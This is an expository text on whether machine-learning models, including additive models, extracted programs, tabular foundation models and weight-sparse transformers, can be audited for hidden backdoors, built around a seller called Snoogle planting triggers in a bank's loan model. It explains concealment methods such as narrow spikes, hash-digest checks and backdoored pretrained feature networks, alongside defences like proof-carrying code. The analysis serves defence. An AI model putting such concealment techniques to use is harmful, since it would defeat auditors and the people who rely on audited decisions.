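A model class is auditable only if the auditor can check every part that affects the output. In a concept bottleneck or prototype network, she can check the final linear layer but not the network in front of it. A generalized additive model, a type that Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, need not have any such unreadable part. Its score is

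b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where *b* is a constant and each *f*ᵢ is a function of a single feature. A loan model might have one curve for income and another for the amount requested. Unlike in a linear score, the curves can bend, so the model can favor moderate loans over very small and very large ones.

With 30 features, the auditor inspects 30 curves. Some additive models also include functions of two features at a time, and 30 features form 30 × 29/2 = 435 pairs. Each of these functions can be shown in a two-dimensional plot. That is many plots to inspect, but together they show the whole model. A model restricted in this way loses some accuracy if the right answer depends on three or more features in combination.

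The plots have to be fine enough to show narrow spikes. Suppose Snoogle adds a spike to the loan-amount curve at every amount that ends in 13 cents. If amounts go up to $50,000 and the auditor plots 1,000 evenly spaced points, she checks only multiples of $50 and misses every spike. But there are only about five million possible amounts in cents, so a computer can evaluate all of them and plot the highest and lowest value in each interval, which would make the spikes obvious. If the model stores its functions as tables with 256 intervals per feature, all 30 curves and 435 pair plots contain about 28.5 million values, which a computer can also check quickly.

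If the model has no pair functions, the auditor can calculate how much changing any set of features could help a customer, much as she can for a linear score. Changing one feature can raise the score by at most the difference between the highest point on its curve and the customer's current point, and the maximum gain from changing several features is the sum of these differences.

Pair functions make the highest possible score hard to find. Suppose each feature gives one of three colors to a country on a map, and the model subtracts a point whenever two neighboring countries share a color. The highest score is zero exactly when three colors are enough for the map, and deciding that is NP-complete. The auditor can still get an upper limit by adding up each function's highest value, although there may be no application that reaches it.

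One curve can also hide a trigger if its feature has too many possible values to check. A 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and checking a billion per second would take almost 600 years. If a deep neural network computed the curve, Snoogle could hide a password check in it. The bank should therefore require each curve to be a table or a function with a limited number of straight pieces, so that the auditor can list every table entry or piece.

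The features must also come straight from the application. If one is a "financial stability" score that a neural network calculates from the applicant's bank statements, its curve shows how the score affects the decision, but Snoogle can still hide a trigger in the network.

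## Are formulas and programs easier to audit than weights?

The auditor can read an additive model because each of its curves depends on only one or two features. A formula can combine many features and still fit on one line, and a program can add branches and loops. She can see the complete rule by reading the formula or program, provided it is short and its inputs come straight from the application.

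### Searching for a formula

Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, describe symbolic regression as a search for a mathematical expression that fits a set of data points. Unlike ordinary regression, which adjusts only the numbers in a fixed form such as a straight line, symbolic regression also searches for the form. Many methods use genetic programming, which keeps a collection of candidate formulas and makes new ones by recombining parts of the best.

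Suppose *y* is 1, 2, 5 and 10 when *x* is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The candidate *x* + 1 is right at the first two points and too low by 2 and 6 at the others. The candidate *x*·*x* is too low by 1 everywhere. Replacing the *x* in the first candidate with the second gives *x*·*x* + 1, which fits every point.

A formula can fit the data and still be the wrong law. Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods on the orbits of six planets, whose periods Kepler found to be proportional to distance to the power 1.5. The result they list as closest to the law was

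1.98 · tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where *a* is the distance and both distance and period are in standard deviations from their averages. Its R², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match, was 1.00 to two decimals. But tanh is an S-shaped curve that never rises above 1, so this formula never gives a period above 2.76 standard deviations. For the planets Kepler knew, that is a little under 40 years, while Uranus takes 84. The six planets don't reveal the mistake, but anyone who knows the shape of tanh can read it from the formula.

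### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is the search for code that reproduces given examples or meets a specification. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) start this search from a trained neural network. Their networks read a sequence one position at a time and carry a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

One network learned to add two binary numbers. Its hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is how many values two bits can take. The method tried every way of matching clusters to pairs of bits, tabulated how each step changed the bits, and kept the shortest code that reproduced the table. If *s* and *t* are the next digits of the two numbers, the code computes

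output = carry ⊕ s ⊕ t,  new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0.

To add the binary numbers 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the code starts from the right with a carry of 0. The rightmost digits, 1 and 1, give output 0 and carry 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, plus that carry give output 0 and carry 1, and the last carry gives output 1. The result is 100, or 4. This is the method children learn at school, and Michaud and colleagues obtained it without showing the computer any human-written code.

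### What a reader can see

Suppose Snoogle adds this term to a credit score that depends on a feature *x*:

10 · exp(−((x − 3.7)/0.01)²).

The term is 10 when *x* is 3.7 and practically zero when *x* is more than 0.04 away. A reader can see the location, height and width of the spike immediately.

Random tests can easily miss the spike. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) counts a formula as correct if it matches the true one, apart from a constant shift or factor, at 1,000 random points with coordinates between −100 and 100. About two times in three, all 1,000 points would miss the part of the spike that exceeds one millionth. Kahlmeyer and colleagues also tried simplifying the difference between the two formulas with algebra software, and got the same results. That agreement is reassuring for a benchmark in which nobody is hiding anything, but with Snoogle's formula, the algebra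 would leave the spike behind.

Snoogle can make the spike harder to read by multiplying out the square:

10 · exp(−10,000x² + 74,000x − 136,900).

The reader now has to do some algebra to find 3.7, although the huge constants are a warning. In a formula with hundreds of terms, she would need software to look for such things.

### How much a short description can hide

A description of *k* bits is too short to store a random trigger much longer than *k* bits. There are 2^*k* such descriptions, so if each model misbehaves on at most a fraction *p* of inputs, all of them together misbehave on at most a fraction 2^*k* · *p*. A random input therefore has at most that chance of being a trigger for any of them. For a single trigger of *n* bits, *p* is 2^(−*n*), so the chance is at most 2^(*k*−*n*). With a 200-bit description and a 256-bit trigger, this is about 10^(−17).

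The bank has to count the digits of the constants as well as the operations. An ordinary computer stores a constant in 64 bits, so ten constants take up 640 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit trigger. If the bank rounds every constant to three significant digits, each keeps about 10 bits plus the position of its decimal point. Rounding may reduce accuracy somewhat, which the bank can measure.

The argument requires a random trigger, as in the flagging game of Christiano and colleagues. If Snoogle can choose the trigger, he can pick one with a short description. For example, an application whose 1,000 features are all "yes" is a 1,000-bit trigger, but the condition "every feature is yes" is only a few words long. The auditor could at least read that condition and see which application meets it.

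### A visible check with an unknown password

She can't do that if the condition involves a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, for example, is a one-way hash function that turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest. Snoogle picks a random 1,000-bit application, computes its digest, and adds one line to the program that approves any application whose digest equals this stored value.

As with the password check that fits into AC0, the auditor can see this line and delete it but can't find an application that passes. So trigger finding fails even though the program is short and completely readable.

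This is consistent with the counting argument, because the program stores only 256 bits, not the 1,000-bit trigger. About one application in 2^256 passes, and that should include roughly 2^744 applications that even Snoogle doesn't know.

Loops make a hash check compact. SHA-256 repeats the same short calculation 64 times, so its code fits on a page, and a program that calls a standard library needs only one line. Written as a circuit, which has no loops, it takes more than 100,000 gates. A bank that accepts only formulas with 20 elementary operations therefore excludes standard hash functions, while a limit of 20 lines of code may not. Legitimate software also compares hashes, for example to check a user's password, but there is no obvious reason to do so when calculating a credit score.

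### What no algorithm can decide

For unrestricted programs, no auditing software can always decide whether a hidden behavior exists. A loan model could first run any program *M* and then approve everyone, so that it approves someone only if *M* eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can decide for every loan model whether it ever approves anyone. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same answers.

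Formulas without loops can cause the same problem. Kahlmeyer and colleagues cite Daniel Richardson's 1968 proof that no algorithm can always decide whether two expressions are equal everywhere if they may combine real numbers with functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. Because sin(π*x*) is zero only when *x* is a whole number, an expression can encode the question of whether an equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can answer all such questions.

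These theorems don't prevent an auditor from analyzing a particular program. The bank can also avoid them by accepting only loop-free code on inputs of limited size. There are then finitely many inputs, so the auditor can in principle always decide whether two programs are equivalent. She would usually do this by turning them into a circuit and using a satisfiability solver to search for an input on which they differ. This search can be infeasible in practice. With the hash check, for example, she might have to try about 2^256 applications to find one that passes.

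### How often searches recover the right formula

An auditor could also use symbolic regression to fit a formula to the outputs of a network she can't read. In benchmarks, these methods often fail to recover the true formula unless it is short.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested in June 2026 how well five methods could recover 1,000 secret formulas. The best, PySR, recovered 29 percent, another recovered 5 percent, and the other three recovered practically none. On a set of physics equations, PySR almost always recovered formulas with one to three operations and almost always failed on those with more than 13. Aldeia and colleagues tested 25 methods on 12 small scientific datasets, and only one method retrieved a known law, which it did only once. The formulas they list as closest to the accepted laws had 3 to 29 symbols.

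Language models can help by suggesting plausible formulas, but they may also have memorized famous equations. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built *LLM-SRBench* from 111 problems that rearrange 100 known physics equations into unfamiliar forms, plus 128 new problems. The best systems found the right form for 31.5 percent of the rearranged problems and 28.1 percent of the new ones. Those systems used language models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini, but *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still reports single-digit success rates for every method it compared on 128 of the benchmark's problems, with GPT-5 judging the answers.

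Other comparisons favor language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that searches guided by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models were much more accurate than PySR on a set of nonlinear physical systems. In *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025), Hua, Li and colleagues claim that their language model is the first to beat traditional methods in both numerical precision and the form of the formula. The studies use different problems and scoring rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

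A bank that wants a readable model can audit and use any formula that is accurate enough, but an auditor who wants to know what a network does needs a formula that is faithful to the network. Even a successful search for a formula that fits the network's sampled answers will usually leave out a rare trigger, because the extra term makes the formula longer without improving the fit. The resulting formula may be a trigger-free replacement for the network, but it is not evidence that the network had no trigger.

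### Turning trained networks into code

Michaud and colleagues extracted programs from neural networks that were right on all their test data for 32 of 62 small tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list. The networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and 16 tasks needed only one. The method failed when the hidden states were too noisy to sort into clean clusters or represented continuous quantities.

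Most of the extracted programs are 10 to 16 lines long, but short code isn't always clear. One program for adding the last five numbers updates five variables with rules such as "*b* − *c* − *d* − *e* + *x* + 480". After Michaud and colleagues simplified the network's weights, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if the network's normalization steps can be replaced with linear ones, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer produced a program of 56 lines and a four-layer one produced a program of 16,201,616.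 Huang and colleagues then removed every part that made little difference to the output. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common.

They call a program faithful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 percent of random inputs. By this standard, they could decompile the networks for 9 of the 14 formal languages where networks trained on short strings also worked on longer ones. They could not decompile any of the networks that failed on longer strings.

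A 90 percent match can't rule out a hidden behavior. If a trigger occurred on one input in a billion, the parts of the network that responded to it would make almost no difference on random inputs, so pruning would probably remove them. The exact translation would keep them, but at 16 million lines it is too long for an auditor to read.

Researchers also replace the networks that control robots and game players with simpler controllers. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 of these controllers to imitate expert networks. In the most reliable methods, the simpler controller acts, the expert labels each situation the controller reaches with the right action, and the controller trains on those labels. One controller, for a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill,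 consists of three linear scores with nine numbers in total. A reader can work through them and find that the controller mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

The decision trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. Some of the simpler controllers could win at Pong, where 20 numbers describe the game's state, but none could master Seaquest, which needs 180. Kohler and colleagues judged the controllers by their game scores, but a controller can score well while disagreeing with the expert in rare situations. They also note that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) addresses this by pruning the trees after distillation, in steps that a reader can follow.

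### When the program is too long to read

Any network can be written as a program. Kohler and colleagues do this to compare controllers fairly, writing out every multiplication and addition as a line of Python. A network with a million weights would become a program with roughly a million multiplications, which would be no easier to understand. Requiring code therefore restricts a seller very little unless the bank also limits how long the code can be.

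But the bank can rely on a program without reading it. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the seller delivers the program with a formal proof that it has some stated property. The bank runs a small, trusted program that checks each step of the proof, so it doesn't have to trust the seller or whatever software wrote the code.

Suppose the bank asks for a proof that changing the last two digits of the loan amount never moves the score by more than 0.01. If Snoogle's program approves any application with a certain digest, changing those digits in a matching application changes the digest and the score jumps. The property is then false, so no valid proof exists, and the bank rejects the program without finding the trigger. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the bank only has to check a proof that Snoogle must supply. The bank will also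 reject honest sellers who can't prove that their programs have this property.

Writing such proofs takes work. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, to prove that their extracted adder is correct for every pair of 10-bit numbers. The Python program has 11 lines, while the Dafny file they prepared by hand has 113. A computer could have tested all million or so pairs instead, but 64-bit numbers form about 3 × 10^38 pairs, which is too many to test, so showing that an adder is correct for all of them would require a proof.

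Language models can now write some programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet given specifications. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), they succeeded on 82.2 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 26.8 percent in Lean, a language designed mainly for mathematical proofs.

A proof covers only the property it states. If Snoogle's program hashes the applicant's name instead of the whole application, changing the loan amount doesn't affect the check. The proof about the last two digits can then be valid even though one secret name still guarantees approval. The bank could ask for a second proof that the name never affects the score, but not for a proof that every decision is correct, because nobody can write down in advance which applicants will repay.

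## Does any auditable class match neural networks in accuracy?

A bank that accepts only auditable models loses little accuracy if one of them predicts repayment about as well as the best model of any kind. That model must also be small enough to audit. A single tree may be easy to audit and a sum of 1,000 trees very accurate, but the bank needs both properties in one model. Additive models come close to the best accuracy on tables of data such as loan applications, but no auditable class comes close at recognizing photographs or writing text.

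### Tables of data

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, hand-picked from 1,053. It rates the models with Elo, the chess rating system. A model rated 400 points above another should do better on about ten datasets for each one where it does worse. The paper also reports the percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset was lower than each other model's.

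The leaderboard has changed as new models were added. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* lists its ratings as of June 2026. The table shows the best version of each model.

| Model | Elo, 2025 | How much lower the best model's error was, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 | Can an auditor check it over every input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, a pre-trained transformer | – | – | 1673 | No known practical method |
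| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% | 1513 | Hard in general |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% | 1433 | Hard in general |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model | 1292 | 14.4% | 1272 | Every curve and pair table, but not always their highest total |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 1171 | Hard in general |
| Linear score | 919 | 30.6% | 962 | Yes |

Based on these ratings, LightGBM was expected to beat the EBM on about 80 percent of datasets in 2025, and the EBM was expected to beat a linear score on about 90 percent. The leading single model's expected win rate against the EBM rose from about 83 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in June 2026.

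Elo counts wins, so it can make a small but consistent advantage look large. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) measures the size of the advantage with AUC. For loans, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults. LightGBM averaged an AUC of 0.9094 over 24 real datasets, and the EBM averaged 0.9080. On loan data, a gap of that size would mean that the EBM ranks 14 more pairs in every 10,000 in the wrong order.

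The EBMs in that comparison had 2,278 components on average, mostly entries in lookup tables. A computer can check that many instantly, but few people would want to read them. Two more compact models, with roughly 100 components each, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC on average (one point is 0.01). A bank that wants people to read the model, and not only software to check it, therefore gives up more accuracy.

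The leaderboard versions are also not quite what an auditor would want. Erickson and colleagues train eight copies of most models on different parts of the data and average their predictions. Averaging the scores of eight additive models would give the bank another additive model, but averaging their probabilities generally wouldn't. The best EBM entry also combines several settings of the training algorithm, which raised its 2025 rating from 1236 to 1292.

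The leaderboard doesn't include single trees. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) compares two ways of building them on 109 datasets. The usual greedy algorithm, CART, picks the best question at each point without looking ahead, while an optimal algorithm searches for the best whole tree of a given depth. At depths three to five, the optimal trees were significantly more accurate. At depth five, which is still small enough to read, they nearly matched greedy trees of unlimited depth that were five times larger. This result doesn't show how far either kind of tree falls short of the best models.

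Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets, and limited ordinary trees to depth six. EBMs and symbolic regression were best at predicting numbers, trees did worse, and linear models were near the bottom. Symbolic regression can evidently predict well even though it rarely recovers the true formula. For yes-or-no decisions, the EBM was slightly ahead, but its scores overlapped heavily with those of trees and logistic regression, which is a linear score converted to a probability. The best method varied by dataset, and Billa and colleagues could not predict it from the dataset's size or other measured properties.

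Rankings also vary between benchmarks. XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, is 413 points ahead of linear models on the June leaderboard. But in Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, which uses a smaller set of 19 datasets, logistic regression rated slightly above XGBoost.

### Transformers that read tables

Most of the recent progress comes from tabular foundation models such as TabPFN-3. These are transformers trained in advance on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. A bank, for example, can give the model its past cases and a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training.

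*Beyond IID* (2026) tests such models on 142 datasets. They were significantly better than every other kind of model on half the datasets, and at least matched the best of the others on another 20 percent. They did worse on datasets with more than 100,000 rows, and when they made predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital. A bank with millions of past loans might therefore still prefer boosted trees.

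*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, the strongest conventional model, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

Such a model would be harder to audit than a network the bank had trained itself, because its answer depends on both the pre-trained weights and the past cases it reads, and either could contain something that triggers a hidden behavior. The weights usually come from another company, so the bank would again have to trust an outside supplier, as it did with Snoogle.

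However, the advantage may not require a more complicated rule for approving loans. Many rules fit a small dataset about equally well, and TabPFN-3 may be better at choosing among them because it was trained on millions of other tables. If so, an additive model trained to imitate TabPFN-3 could keep much of its accuracy. The June leaderboard lists no such model.

### The argument that simple accurate models exist

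Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterward. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether such decisions ever require an opaque model, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable one.

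Later work tries to explain when a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one. It starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and used it to describe how many different models can fit the same data.

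*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set must include a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, and the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, meaning some complex model together with every model within δ of it. The simple model closest to the center is then in the ball, and therefore in the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model. If the set contains several such balls that don't overlap, each contains its own simple model.

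*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that noise makes the set larger. Suppose luck affects repayment so much that even an ideal model is wrong about 40 percent of borrowers. A simpler model that gives the opposite answer for some group of borrowers is wrong about 60 percent of them, which is only 20 points worse. If the two models disagree on 2.5 percent of all borrowers, the simpler model's overall error is half a percentage point higher. Without noise, it would be 2.5 points higher.

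A bank can't easily measure its Rashomon set, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule of thumb. The bank trains many different kinds of model, and if they all do about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple, accurate model may exist. The near-tie between LightGBM and the EBM on 24 datasets is consistent with this. But linear scores did much worse in TabArena, so not every kind of simple model is as accurate.

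The Rashomon set also contains backdoored models. A rare trigger barely changes a model's error, so if a clean model is well within the set, its backdoored versions are in the set too. The theory gives the bank a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't make the complex models in the set any safer.

### Objections to the argument

The theorem requires the simple class to approximate every complex model closely, which is a demanding condition. Low-degree polynomials can do this for smooth functions of a few variables, but depth-5 trees can't do it for image classifiers, because a depth-5 tree uses at most five of an image's thousands of color values to classify it.

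According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), more complex models can be more accurate when the true function is complex and there are enough data, spread widely enough over the possible values, to fit them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes, however, that they are not necessarily more accurate.

A theorem that a simple model exists also doesn't show how to find it. Billa and colleagues report that training takes much longer with methods designed to produce sparse models, and they call this extra time an "interpretability tax".

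*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) adds that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. This matters less for an audit, because whether a program can check every entry in an additive model's tables does not depend on anyone's judgment of how clear the model is.

Measured trade-offs between accuracy and interpretability tend to be modest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from drug research. Ensembles were the most accurate, but interpretable models lost only a limited amount of accuracy. The paper also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

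### Images, text and control

In a loan application, each field means something by itself. In a photograph, shifting the camera slightly changes almost every color value without changing what the picture shows, so a model has to combine many values to recognize anything.

In 2011, Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng grouped similar small patches of images, then described each image by how closely its parts resembled each group. A linear classifier using these features identified 79.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best of Hu and colleagues' certified networks reached 92.7 percent, although its certificates cover only faint changes to an image. A vision transformer published by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues in 2020 reached 99.5 percent. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the certified network reached 57.0 percent and the transformer about 88.6 percent. The transformer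 had first trained on some 300 million other images, so the restriction doesn't account for the entire gap.

Linear models do better on text when the task is only to classify it. In 2012, Sida Wang and Christopher Manning used a linear model based on single words and word pairs to classify film reviews as favorable or unfavorable, with 91.2 percent accuracy. Transformers later passed 96 percent. The linear model makes more than twice as many mistakes, but an auditor can look up the weight of every word.

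Predicting the next word is much harder for a readable model. A table of five-word sequences is about the simplest language model, and a computer can scan all of it. On a standard collection of a billion words of news text, such a table had a perplexity of 67.6, which is equivalent to choosing among about 68 equally likely words. In 2019, a transformer called Transformer-XL reached 21.8 on the same collection. A five-word table also can't answer a question that depends on an earlier paragraph.

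In control tasks, the number of inputs matters most. Kohler and colleagues' readable controllers worked for Pong but not for Seaquest, which has nine times as many inputs. When a controller has only a few inputs, a dilemma like the bank's may not arise, because a verifier may be able to check an ordinary neural network directly, as with the networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

### A linear layer on learned features

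Developers often combine a readable model with an accurate one by training a linear layer on the numbers that a large pre-trained network produces. The result can be nearly as accurate as the best networks, and the part they trained is a linear score.

The auditor's formulas for linear scores still apply, but only to changes in the features. Write the score as *w*·φ(*x*), where φ is the pre-trained network. If a customer changes *x* to *x*′, the score changes by

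w·(φ(x′) − φ(x)).

The auditor can read *w*, but to bound the change in score she also needs to know how much φ's output can change, and φ is the network she couldn't check.

She could ignore the network and assume the 768 features can take any combination of values between −1 and 1. With weights of 0.05 or −0.05, the score could then change by as much as 2 × 768 × 0.05, or 76.8. If the features vary independently on ordinary inputs, the score typically stays within about 3 of zero. Her limit is correct but far too loose to rule out a trigger.

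Training the linear layer honestly doesn't solve this, because a key like the one for the cosine network works regardless of the weights the bank learns. So a single backdoored feature network could affect every bank that builds on it.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to restrict the whole network so that people can follow its calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, work done at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

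They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they removed every other part by fixing its activity at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

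The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

The researchers solved a small case of trigger finding by reading one of these circuits. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute this average, and when they tested long nested lists, the model closed them incorrectly. The same inputs also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

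But nobody planted that failure, and the method offers no guarantee about rare inputs. The circuit search keeps only the parts that matter on examples of the task, so it would remove a part that responds only to a trigger. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. An auditor looking for a trigger would have to follow the other 32 as well.

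Sparsity doesn't prevent a seller from adding a signature check, either. A circuit of two-input gates is sparse, since each gate needs only a few weights. A check with 100,000 gates would need a few hundred thousand nonzero weights, while the larger sparse models have tens of millions. The seller would still have to fit the check into the available layers, perhaps by having customers include a record of the verification in the trigger. But the auditor would have a better chance of noticing such a check in a sparse network.

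*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. This helps anyone trying to interpret the model, but a hidden behavior could depend on the weights that remain unexplained.

Making a model sparser without changing its number of weights makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and will probably never match the most capable models. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two, so that people could study the sparse model instead. These results are preliminary. Like any imitation trained on ordinary inputs, the sparse copy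 may also fail to learn the trigger for a hidden behavior.

### Too little effort, or a real limit?

Some researchers think the gap exists mainly because few people have tried to close it. Their best evidence comes from tabular data, where researchers have spent years improving additive models and optimal trees. On the 24 real datasets, an additive model came within 0.0014 AUC of boosted trees. Effort has also helped with transformers. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the model became more capable and easier to interpret.

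Others think that capable models need the same kinds of computation that make concealment possible. The clearest case is a general-purpose language model, which people want to follow written instructions, including long calculations. A model that can reliably follow any such procedure can also verify a digital signature, so no model class too weak to check signatures could do this job.

That argument doesn't apply to a model with one narrow task, because predicting repayment or recognizing birds doesn't obviously require cryptography. But even a single AND gate can hide a trigger, so the bank also has to limit how many features a model can combine, as shallow trees and additive models do. Repayment seems to depend mostly on one or two features at a time, so the limit barely reduces accuracy. It would hurt the accuracy of an image classifier, which has to combine hundreds of color values just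 to find an edge or a wing.

This makes a real limit plausible for images and text, but nobody has proved one. A model could in principle combine many inputs in ways that help it recognize objects but are no use for checking passwords. The certified networks and sparse transformers are early attempts at something similar, but they have not yet settled the question. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their sparse transformers interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion.
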